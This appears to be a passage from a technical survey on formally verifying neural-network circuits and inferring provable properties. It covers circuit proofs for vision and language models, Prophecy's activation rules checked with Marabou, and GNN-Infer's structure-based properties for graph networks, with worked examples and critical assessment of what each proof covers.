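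The final circuit has three edges, which run from the token embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to a single program head, and from the head to the output. It satisfies all four properties on the 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one edge changes the choice on 640 of them. The robustness radius ranges from 0.0151 to 0.0364, above the required 0.01. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, is about 3.6% higher than before the programs were installed.

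### What the solver adds

Somani verifies a rebuilt model, and does not claim that the original model's attention followed the installed program or that the original model contained a three-edge circuit. With both program heads removed, the full rebuilt model still answers 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. A proof about the circuit therefore shows that the circuit can do the task on these prompts, but not that the full model depends on it.

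A program could also check much of the result by running through the list of prompts. Equivalence requires one comparison per prompt, invariance requires comparing pairs of prompts, and edge necessity requires rerunning the circuit with each edge removed in turn. The full check took 66.61 seconds, almost all of it spent simplifying the circuit and evaluating it on each prompt, and Somani measured no time at all for solver search.

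Somani accepts that enumeration is enough to compare decisions on listed prompts, but argues that verification adds exact invariance relations, witnesses that each edge is necessary, continuous robustness radii, explicit counterexamples and a traceable path from the stored weights to exact arithmetic. The radii go beyond any list of prompts, and exact arithmetic rules out rounding errors in the check. But the invariance relations and edge witnesses are finite comparisons, which exact evaluation alone could provide. The solver contributed more in the surrogate experiment, where it found an input missing from the dataset.

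### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use network verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the unmodified network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed the same input to both, and check whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. The pair forms one larger feedforward network, so an existing verifier, in their case α,β-CROWN, can run this check.

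For the maximum network, take the circuit that keeps only h₂, and let each input vary by up to 0.1 around (0.3, 0.8). Then x₁ is always below x₂ and x₂ is positive, so both removed neurons are 0 and the circuit is exact. If the inputs may vary by up to 0.3, x₁ can be 0.6 while x₂ is 0.5, and the circuit is wrong by 0.1, which a test at the centre alone would not reveal.

Their other guarantee, on patched values, requires the circuit to stay within δ of the full network when the removed components take any values they could have on inputs from a region. Suppose this region contains all inputs between 0 and 1. The circuit that passes with zero patching fails this stricter test, because the removed neuron h₁ can be as large as 1, so at (0.3, 0.8) the circuit could output 1.8 instead of 0.8.

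To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the verifier can still prove agreement without it. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a version that only tests agreement on the sample images. The table shows average sizes and times when the input varies and the removed components are set to zero.

| Dataset | Components in network | Size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, proved circuit | Seconds per proved circuit |
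|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, because the algorithm removes a component only when it can certify the removal. The sampled circuits had to agree with the network on only three unaltered images, so their failures are not surprising. The comparison does show that robustness requires few extra components when the region is small. On MNIST, increasing the permitted change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the average circuit size to 28.75 of 31 neurons. The guarantee then covers almost the whole network, much as the bracket circuit did.

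Each guarantee also covers only inputs close to three images, which belong to the same class in the classification tasks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the main criterion allows the correct class's score to differ by up to 2 between circuit and network and ignores the other classes, so the circuit could choose a different class from the network. In a separate MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to score higher than the runner-up, and the proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

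### When a circuit is as small as possible

A proof of agreement does not show that a circuit is minimal. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components whose outputs are combined by exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0. Together they output x₂, because the repeated values cancel.

The first three components also output x₂, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one component. Checking single removals can therefore stop too early. (Hadad and colleagues present the first five components as a circuit that fails even this single-removal test, but in fact removing any one of the five changes the output.)

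If adding components can never break a faithful circuit, one pass of the algorithm is enough to ensure that no part of the resulting circuit can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit is robust to both input changes and patching, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs can also arise from a single input. The last condition is hard to meet, and the maximum network fails it. There, h₂ is positive only if x₂ is positive, and h₃ only if x₂ is negative, so no single input can make both positive, though a mixture of activations from two inputs can.

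### Guarantees for language models

Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with pretrained language models and leave attention in place. They ask whether a head keeps attending most to the same token when the vectors representing the prompt change slightly. In the first layer, the difference between two attention scores is a quadratic formula in these changes, which the method bounds directly. Suppose that a rival's score minus the leader's is

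−1 + 0.3α₁ − 0.2α₂ + 0.4α₁α₂

where α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1. The last three terms can add at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the difference is always negative and the leader stays ahead.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to two first-layer heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, one head attended to the expected token in all 60 and the other in 36. When each entry could change by up to 0.0005, the first head was still certified on all 60 prompts but the second on only one, so the pair passed jointly on only one. Another pair of heads passed on all 60, so the method can certify some pairs.

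These changes are far smaller than replacing a word. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Beyond the first layer, their method also relies on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but these results are weaker than the fully analytical ones for the first layer.

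A related problem arises when researchers replace a whole MLP with something easier to read. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few active neurons. A sparse autoencoder similarly reconstructs the vector passing through a layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to bound the difference between the original's output and the replacement's over a region of activations. In GPT-2 they found large gaps, which generally widened in later layers. Adversarial search also found large errors, so loose bounds can't fully explain the gaps.

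Training one sparse autoencoder to be easier to verify cut the proven bound by about 90%. But of its 20 most active features, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 for all inputs in the region. The language model itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The regions are also based on sampled activations at each layer, and at one layer they would have to be about five times larger for the proofs to combine into one for the whole model.

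| Work | Object checked | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani | Rebuilt circuit in a GPT-2-scale model | 1,280 prompts, plus changes to the final vector | Right choice between candidate tokens |
| Hadad and colleagues | Circuits in small vision networks | All images close to a few samples | Output within δ of the full network's |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention heads in pretrained models | All vectors close to a prompt's | Most-attended token stays the same |
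| Ladner and Althoff | Replacements for parts of GPT-2 | A region of activations at one layer | Output within δ of the original part's |

Only Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit inside an unmodified network reproduces that network's output over a continuous region. Zhang and colleagues say the next step for language models is to certify circuits whose heads feed into one another.

Other papers guarantee different properties. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses an explanation of a one-layer transformer to shorten a proof that the model's accuracy exceeds some bound. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same after limited edits to the dataset used to find it, but not that the circuit matches the model on new inputs.

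Proofs about symbolic programs can also cover more than a finite list of prompts. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies a small counting-based language designed to express what transformers can compute. One program accepts a string of brackets if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs for an existing model checker, which can prove properties for strings of every length, although no method can settle every case. They learn the programs from examples, not from a trained transformer's weights, so a proof about a program is not yet a proof about any particular transformer.

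## Inferring properties from the feedforward network

A verifier needs a property to check, and for many networks nobody has written one. For example, no specification states which arrangements of pixels make an image a 5. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed deriving candidate preconditions from the on/off states of the network's inner neurons. Inputs that lead to the same answer often switch the same neurons on and off. If a combination of states appears in the data only with the answer "5", it may also guarantee that answer, and a solver can try to prove that it does.

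### From activations to a rule

The 2019 prototype required users to edit its code and call the solver themselves. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a version that runs from the command line. This version needs a network, a postcondition and a set of representative inputs, and it works in six steps.

1. Run every input through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer, either as on/off states or as numbers.
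2. Label each run by whether the output satisfies the postcondition. If the postcondition is a predicted class, the label can be the class itself.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations, testing one neuron at each branching point.
4. Find the pure leaves, which are those where all the training inputs have the same label. The tests on the path to such a leaf, joined by "and", form a precondition.
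5. Count the training inputs that satisfy the precondition (the rule's support), and measure on held-out data how often the rule is right.
6. Give the rule with the most support to Marabou.

The 2019 paper illustrates the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two scores:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

y₁ = c − d, y₂ = d − c

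The postcondition is that class 1 wins, meaning y₁ > y₂. Five inputs give these records for the first hidden layer:

| Input | a | b | Class 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Suppose the tree tests a first. The branch "a off" contains only (0, 1). On the other branch, the tree tests b. The leaf "a on, b on" is mixed, so Prophecy discards it. The leaf "a on, b off" is pure and gives the rule "if a is on and b is off, class 1 wins", with a support of 2. This rule is correct for all inputs, because when b = 0 and a > 0, c is 0.5a and d is 0, so y₁ = 0.5a and y₂ = −0.5a.

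If the tree tests b first, the leaf "b off" is already pure, and the rule becomes "if b is off, class 1 wins". The usual measures of purity favour this order because it separates the five inputs better. The shorter rule has the same support and no exceptions in the data, but it is false. At (−1, 0) both neurons are off and both scores are 0, so class 1 doesn't win.

When the solver finds a counterexample, the 2019 method strengthens the rule by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all supporting inputs. In this example, this adds "a on" and produces the correct rule. If the stronger rule also fails, the method fixes the on/off state of the whole layer to match one supporting input. If the proof still fails, it discards the rule.

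### Input properties and layer properties

The rule "a on, b off" describes the region of the input space where x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Any pattern that includes every neuron feeding into the neurons it mentions also describes a region defined by linear inequalities. The state of each first-layer neuron gives one linear inequality on the input. Once all these states are known, every second-layer neuron receives an affine function of the input, so its state gives another linear inequality, and so on through the layers. Such a region is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. Gopinath and colleagues call a precondition of this kind an input property.

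A layer property constrains neurons at one inner layer and leaves the earlier layers free. Its region can be in several pieces. Take one input x and let

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(−x), w = ReLU(u + v − 1)

The pattern "w on" holds when x > 1 or x < −1. Also specifying the states of u and v restricts it to one of these intervals, since u is on for the right-hand interval and v for the left-hand one. In general, a layer property is a union of input properties, one for each combination of states in the earlier layers. If k neurons feed into the pattern, there are up to 2ᵏ of these input properties, many of them empty.

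Layer properties therefore tend to cover more data. In the two-class example, the second-layer pattern "c on, d off" also guarantees class 1, and it covers (1, 0), which the first-layer rule missed. The difference was large on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. Gopinath and colleagues tested one of its networks on 384,221 labelled inputs and found a pattern at the fifth of six hidden layers that occurred with "clear of conflict" on 109,417 of them. They extracted and proved 3,600 input properties from this pattern, at about a minute each, but these covered only 5,532 inputs.

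They proved a version of the layer pattern itself within five minutes, after two refinements. The pattern covered 109,417 inputs before refinement, and the proved version may cover fewer, because the final kind of refinement fixes the whole layer to match one example.

The choice of layer also affects how informative a rule is. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern too close to the output may cover every input with the desired answer while explaining nothing. In the extreme case, the precondition and the postcondition are both that class 1 has the highest score.

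### Dropping neurons while the proof holds

The 2019 paper's second method needs only one starting input but calls the solver many times. It begins with the input's activation signature, the on/off state of every ReLU. If the signature alone doesn't guarantee the postcondition, the method adds the postcondition as a condition on the input and stops. This is possible because the network is affine on the signature's region, so a linear condition on the output is also a linear condition on the input.

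For the input (1, −1), the signature is "a on, b off, c on, d off". If the signature is sufficient, the method removes one layer at a time from the pattern, starting with the last, until the proof fails. It then restores the layer it just removed and tries to remove that layer's neurons individually.

- Without c and d, the pattern still guarantees class 1.
- Without a and b as well, no condition is left and the proof fails, so the method restores both.
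- Without a, the tie at (−1, 0) is a counterexample, so a stays.
- Without b, (4, 3) is a counterexample, so b stays.

The result is the same rule as the tree's. It is minimal, because removing either condition makes it false. One pass over the neurons is enough to guarantee a minimal rule, because adding a condition only excludes inputs and so can't invalidate a proof. A neuron that was necessary in a larger pattern therefore remains necessary in a smaller one. The search for minimal circuits has no such guarantee in general. A minimal rule isn't always the most general one, since starting from another input can lead to a different pattern.

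For a network with n layers of at most m neurons, the method makes at most n + m solver calls. On a small digit classifier with ten layers of ten ReLUs, the input properties it found were each supported by between 1 and 3,904 training images. Learning a tree takes much less computation, because the solver checks each finished rule only once or a few times. For the ACAS Xu network, tree learning took an average of 45 seconds per layer.

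### Rules for handwritten digits

The 2025 version also allows numerical thresholds, such as "neuron 3 is at most 1,778.3". Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate it on a convolutional network whose last two layers have 32 and ten neurons. The network was trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The first two rules below are for images the network correctly classifies as a particular digit, and the third is for images it misclassifies. Precision is the share with the right label among images that satisfy the precondition. Recall is the share that satisfy the precondition among images with that label.

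| Rule | Layer and conditions | Training support | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 10 neurons, thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Digit 2 | 32 neurons, on/off | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Misclassified | 32 neurons, thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules have a training precision of 100% because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves. This can be misleading, since about 5% of the held-out images that satisfy the digit-2 rule are not correctly classified as 2.

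Marabou proved the digit-5 rule in 15 seconds. For the digit-2 rule, it ruled out six of the nine wrong answers, the digits 4 to 9, but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole run took 20 minutes. Because each wrong answer had its own query, the partial result still means that no input in the region checked gets a label from 4 to 9.

The success with digit 5 is less impressive than it seems, because its rule applies to the last layer, which has one neuron for each digit. The thresholds require the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the neurons for all other digits except 9 to be at most 1,778.3, which already excludes eight of the nine wrong answers. The limit for 9 is 2,664, so the solver had to exclude only 9 by other means. This is close to the uninformative case that the 2019 paper warned about. The digit-2 rule applies one layer earlier and reveals more about how the network reaches its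 answer, but it was harder to prove.

### What the solver proves

In the 2025 procedure, the solver checks only some of the inputs that satisfy the rule. The procedure collects the training inputs that support the rule and computes the smallest and largest value of each input variable and each activation at the chosen layer. These ranges form one box for the inputs and another for the activations. The solver checks only inputs that lie in the first box and whose activations lie in the second. If the solver can't complete the proof, the procedure shrinks the boxes.

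| Round | Activations at the chosen layer | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within the observed ranges | Within the observed ranges |
| 2 | Exactly those of one example | Within the observed ranges |
| 3 | Exactly those of one example | Exactly that example |

In the two-class network, the rule "a on, b off" has two supporting inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1). In the input box, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ is fixed at −1. In the activation box, a ranges from 1 to 2 and b is fixed at 0. A first-round proof therefore covers a line segment, while the unrestricted rule covers an infinite wedge that also contains (−5, −10).

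Gopinath and colleagues call these boxes over-approximations, and they do contain all the supporting examples and usually much else. But every supporting example meets the rule's thresholds, so the activation box lies entirely within those thresholds. The solver therefore checks only part of the rule's region. The proof doesn't cover a new image of a 5 that satisfies the rule but has one pixel brighter than in any of the 4,332 supporting images. The 78% recall measures how many images the rule covers, and the proof may cover fewer.

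Gopinath and colleagues point out that the third round always succeeds because it checks one example whose answer is already known. They use this to show that the procedure terminates. But if no connection bypasses the chosen layer, the second round must also succeed, apart from timeouts and numerical errors. The later layers receive exactly the same numbers as they did for the example, so they give the same answer. Only a proof in the first round therefore provides new information. The 2019 refinements were less drastic, because even the last one fixed only the neurons' on/off states and left the values of the active neurons free.

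A proof also can't establish that the network's answer is correct. Prophecy can learn a rule from correctly classified images, as it did for digits 5 and 2, but the solver can only check that the network chooses that digit. The same problem arises in the 2025 paper's regression example, a network that predicts aerofoil noise. The rule was learned for predictions within 0.192 of the true value. Since the true value is unknown for new inputs, the solver received a weaker postcondition, that the output lies no more than 0.192 outside the range of the supporting examples' outputs.

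### Activation patterns as specifications

Other researchers have proved activation patterns without any box. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that robustness proofs cover only tiny regions around known examples. In MNIST, even the two most similar images of the same digit differ in some pixel by clearly more than 0.05, the largest change considered in the 2021 verification competition, so proving robustness around every training image would still not cover the test images.

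Their patterns can include neurons from all the hidden layers, and they find the patterns by counting instead of fitting a tree. For each digit, they compute the share of its training images that activate each neuron. With a parameter δ of 0.99, the pattern includes a neuron as "on" if at least 99% of the images activate it, and as "off" if at most 1% do. Lowering δ adds neurons, which makes the pattern stricter. The table shows how many test images satisfy the pattern for digit 1.

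| δ | Images of 1 (of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image satisfying the pattern as a 1. The pattern matches 84% of the test images of that digit. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 84% of the data on MNIST, but the proof reported in the paper is for digit 1. At the same δ, the patterns for the other digits match between 71% and 82% of their test images. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can satisfy the patterns of two digits at once. With δ = 1, they could construct an image satisfying both patterns for every pair of digits.

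An activation pattern across many layers makes the solver's task easier, even though no box bounds the region, because the solver never has to split on a ReLU whose state the pattern fixes. By contrast, a Prophecy rule at a late layer leaves all the earlier ReLUs undecided. However, fewer inputs satisfy a pattern that fixes more neurons.

Patterns were less successful on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Geng and colleagues combined them with boxes around seven images for which the competition's robustness properties were known to fail. When each pixel could change by up to 0.12, ten times the original limit, they proved robustness for three of the seven images with δ = 0.9. Each test considered only one wrong class.

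Many neurons in such patterns are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove neurons as long as Marabou can still complete the proof, much as Gopinath and colleagues did in 2019. Removing neurons leaves fewer conditions to satisfy, so the pattern covers a larger region. Their example is a set of ACAS Xu inputs describing a head-on encounter, for which the network advises a weak left turn.

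| Source of the specification | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns from the three points and their surroundings | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same kind of pattern after removing neurons | 32.43% |

Even the largest proved region covers only a third of the inputs that receive this advice. Since each removal requires a solver call, the 2024 paper also describes two faster methods. One samples which neurons to remove. The other uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons are essential, and calls the solver only at the end. The second method produced patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but no verifier could handle a network of that size, so these patterns remain unproved.

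### Uses of the rules

A layer pattern can split a difficult proof in two. To prove that A implies B, one can prove that A implies a pattern at some layer and that the pattern implies B. Each proof then involves only part of the network. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2019 on three ACAS Xu properties, each stating that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a given input region.

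| Property | Direct check with Reluplex | With the layer-5 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | No answer after 12 hours | 1 hour, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For property 1, the pattern covered all 195 training inputs in the region, and the team could split the proof as planned after fixing the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For the other two properties, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the training inputs, so the team proved the postcondition separately for each combination of earlier states that occurred with the pattern, then divided the rest of the region among parallel jobs. Some of the time saved on these two properties may come from running many jobs at once.

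Input properties can also explain a decision. Their regions are convex, so a linear-programming solver can find a box inside one. Every input in the box provably gets the same answer, which is not guaranteed for the 2025 boxes drawn around data. A related technique starts from one input and frees its variables one by one, as long as the solver can still prove the rule. For one ACAS Xu input, this showed that the speeds of both aircraft did not affect the answer once the distance and the two angles were fixed. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and that they had not known it.

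Some uses of the inferred rules do not require proof. On an eight-layer MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues stopped the computation early whenever an image satisfied a rule that was at least 98% accurate on validation data. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. The 2025 tool can also monitor a network in use. It learns rules for correct and incorrect predictions at several layers, checks which rules a new input satisfies, and reports "correct", "incorrect" or, in a tie, "uncertain". Researchers have also used Prophecy's rules to choose which neurons to repair and to detect inputs that contain a backdoor trigger.

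### Rules without a surrogate

The tree learner needs only a list of activations and labels. The activations don't have to come from a feedforward network, so inferring likely rules doesn't require a conversion. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues tried this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing between captions for "car" and "truck". Of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks, it classified 98.12% correctly.

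For all 97 misclassified pictures and 400 correctly classified ones, the team recorded the output of a normalisation step in the 18th layer of the image encoder. This output has 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 values per picture. The team gave Prophecy these values, with each picture labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and it extracted rules in 81 seconds.

| Rule for | Conditions | Training support | Training recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
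|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | 6 | 277 | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| Incorrect classification | 3 | 21 | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

The held-out results give little support to Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules show potential. The percentages imply that the held-out set contained 100 correct and 49 incorrect classifications. The rule for correct classification matched 69 of the 100 and 34 of the 49, or about 69% of each group. Its precision of 67% equals the share of correct cases in the set. With 263,168 values per picture and only 348 training pictures, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by chance.

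A second experiment treated correct cars, incorrect cars, correct trucks and incorrect trucks as four separate labels. The rules for the two correct groups reached a precision of about 59%, compared with a base rate of about a third for each group in the held-out set. Some of this gain may come from distinguishing cars from trucks rather than right answers from wrong ones. The rules for the two incorrect groups found only 4 of the 49 errors.

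The team did not prove any of these rules. Proving them with a solver would require representing the encoder's remaining layers, including their attention, and the comparison with the captions.

### Recording a converted graph network

GNN-Infer, by contrast, runs Prophecy on a surrogate. To obtain data, Nguyen and colleagues store the training graphs in the graph database Neo4j and search it for every occurrence of the structure. They run the surrogate on the features from each occurrence and record the state of each ReLU, which input to each maximum is largest, and conditions on the output.

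When the aggregation is a maximum, it matters which input is the largest, or the winner. The 2019 paper treated a max-pooling neuron like a ReLU and recorded only whether its output was positive. That is enough to fit a tree, but it doesn't determine which affine function the network computes. For example, max(5, 3) and max(3, 5) are both positive, but the first equals its first input and the second equals its second. For a maximum over k inputs, recording the winner adds the k − 1 missing linear inequalities, which state that the winner is at least as large as each of the other inputs. Sums and means need no recording point, because they are affine.

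In the breadth-first-search example, the surrogate computes s₀′ = max(s₀, s₁) for node 0, where 1 means visited and 0 means unvisited. When s₀ ≥ s₁, the output equals s₀, so the postcondition "s₀′ = 1" becomes the input condition s₀ = 1. The inequality is then redundant, because s₁ is never more than 1, and the property is "if s₀ = 1, then s₀′ = 1". The case where s₁ is larger gives "if s₁ = 1, then s₀′ = 1" in the same way. The postcondition "s₀′ = 0" requires the maximum to be 0, so neither value can be above 0 and the precondition is s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 0. Nguyen and colleagues report these three properties for the structure. The first two depend on the features staying between 0 and 1. If s₁ could be 5, the output would be 5 even when s₀ = 1.

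Prophecy's rules are guaranteed to be correct only if Marabou has returned a proof of them, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the tool's properties as guaranteed because Marabou verifies them. If the proof covers only boxes around the training data, so does the guarantee for the graph network.

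## Extending a property from one graph to many

GNN-Infer converts the network only on structures with a few nodes, but graphs in real data are usually much larger. Nguyen and colleagues therefore extend the properties inferred for each structure to every graph that contains it. The proofs do not cover the extended properties, so the researchers adjust these properties to fit the data.

### Choosing the structures

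GNN-Infer first uses an explanation tool to find which part of a graph seems to determine each prediction. A second tool then finds the parts that recur across the dataset.

The explanation tool is GNNExplainer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from the fact that a node's prediction depends only on the nodes whose messages can reach it and on the edges those messages travel along. Within this region they look for a small subgraph S that reveals as much as possible about the predicted class Y, measured by the mutual information

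MI = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since H(Y) is fixed for a trained network, the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty when the network runs on it alone.

A graph with twenty edges has about a million possible subgraphs, too many to try for every prediction. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, weakens the edge accordingly, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes a common implementation in which the loss has three parts. One measures how much the prediction on the weakened graph differs from the original prediction, one penalises the total weight, and one pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

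The breadth-first-search network shows how this works. Suppose that node 0 is unvisited and receives edges from node 1, which is visited, and node 2, which is not. With edge weights m₁ and m₂, the network outputs max(m₁ · 1, m₂ · 0) = m₁ for node 0. If this output is read as the probability of "visited", and the third part is left out, the loss is

−ln m₁ + α(m₁ + m₂)

where α sets the strength of the size penalty. The weight m₂ only adds to the penalty, so it falls to 0. If α is at most 1, m₁ rises to 1. The explanation is then the edge from node 1, which is indeed why node 0 becomes visited.

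GNN-Infer runs GNNExplainer separately for each target node, meaning each node whose prediction needs explaining. It keeps the nodes and edges with scores above 0.8 and discards their feature values, which leaves one influential structure per prediction.

The second tool is gSpan, a program for finding frequent subgraphs. Yan and Han, in *gSpan* (2002), define a subgraph's support as the number of graphs in a collection that contain it, and search for all connected subgraphs whose support reaches a chosen minimum. The search grows each pattern one edge at a time. It abandons a pattern when the support drops below the minimum, because adding edges can't increase it. GNN-Infer applies gSpan to the influential structures, not to the original graphs, so the support counts how many explanations contain a pattern. On a seven-node search example, Nguyen and colleagues obtain two structures, a single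 node and a pair of nodes joined by one edge. (One sentence of their paper names another mining tool, Subdue, but the overview and the timing results name gSpan.)

### What the selection misses

The scores depend on settings that have nothing to do with the network. In the example above, the best value of m₁ is 1/α whenever α is above 1. With α = 2, the edge from node 1 scores 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8, although it is the only cause of the prediction. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as five-node "houses" attached to a larger graph, and it identified the patterns better than the alternatives. But they set the size limit to the true size of the pattern, which nobody knows for a real network.

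Redundant causes are another problem. If nodes 1 and 3 are both visited and both send messages to node 0, either edge is enough to explain the prediction, and the size penalty favours keeping only one. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes GNNExplainer's objective as capturing sufficiency, which fits this behaviour. Which edge is kept can depend on chance, because the weights may start from random values, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) notes, and Ying and colleagues expect gradient descent to find only a local minimum.

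Edge weights also can't show that a prediction depends on something being absent. Suppose that node 0 and all its neighbours are unvisited. Every message is 0 whatever its weight, so changing the weights never changes the prediction "unvisited", and the size penalty removes every edge. The explanation then contains only node 0, even though a single visited neighbour would have changed the prediction.

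A low score is similarly ambiguous, because removing an edge lowers the loss whether the edge makes no difference or counts against the prediction. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the scores don't show whether an edge or feature has a positive or negative effect. GNN-Infer may therefore discard the edges most likely to overturn a prediction in another graph.

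The mining step favours small, common patterns. A pattern's support is never higher than that of its parts, so a single node always ranks first. If the network makes a serious mistake on a structure that appears in only a few explanations, that structure may fall below the minimum support, in which case GNN-Infer will never analyse it. gSpan also ignores disconnected patterns. This matters little when the network classifies nodes, because GNNExplainer's explanations then tend to be connected, but Ying and colleagues note that an explanation may consist of several separate pieces when the network classifies whole graphs.

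Changing the method's settings cannot make up for missing data. In their 2022 proposal, Nguyen and colleagues say that the method analyses a network only over graphs about which it has some information, and that a better sample yields more structures and more accurate ones. If an input graph contains none of the structures, they suggest adding that graph to the data and repeating the selection.

### Two structure conditions

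An exact property requires the input graph G to have exactly the structure S. This means that some one-to-one mapping h from all the nodes of G to all the nodes of S preserves both edges and gaps:

(i, j) is an edge of G if and only if (h(i), h(j)) is an edge of S.

Such graphs are called isomorphic, and they differ only in the names of their nodes. The looser condition requires only that G contains S, which is known as subgraph isomorphism. Here h maps the nodes of S to different nodes of G, and the requirement runs in one direction:

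if (i, j) is an edge of S, then (h(i), h(j)) is an edge of G.

G may therefore have more nodes than S, and also more edges between the nodes that match those of S. For example, suppose S has two nodes and an edge from node 1 to node 0, apart from the self-loops that the network adds to every graph. The two-node graph with edges in both directions contains S. On S itself, node 1 receives input only from itself, so it stays unvisited if it is unvisited now. On the graph with both edges, node 1 becomes visited if node 0 is visited, so the property fails even though no node was added.

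A graph can contain S in many places. Each mapping h that satisfies the condition is a match, and a relaxed property applies to every match. Testing whether one graph contains another is NP-complete in general, as Yan and Han note, but manageable for structures with only a few nodes.

### How the proof is lost

For the structure with an edge from node 1 to node 0, the surrogate computes s₀′ = max(s₀, s₁). Marabou can prove the property "if s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 0, then s₀′ = 0" for this structure.

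In Nguyen and colleagues' seven-node graph, node 0 receives edges from nodes 1, 2 and 4, and only node 1 of these is visited. The edge from node 2 to node 0 matches the structure. Nodes 0 and 2 are both unvisited, so the relaxed property predicts that node 0 stays unvisited. The network actually computes

s₀′ = max(s₀, s₁, s₂, s₄) = max(0, 1, 0, 0) = 1

and node 0 becomes visited because of node 1. The proof contains no error. It concerns a function of two variables, and the network on this graph computes a function that also depends on a third and a fourth.

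The explanation step doesn't prevent this. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) observes that explanations based on mutual information imply that the rest of the graph can be discarded without affecting the prediction. This is true for the edge from node 1 to node 0, but GNN-Infer then applies the same structure to the edge from node 2, which explains nothing about node 0.

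A graph that has exactly the structure S also contains S, so a counterexample found on the surrogate also refutes the relaxed property. A proof on the surrogate, however, covers only one of the infinitely many graphs the relaxed property applies to.

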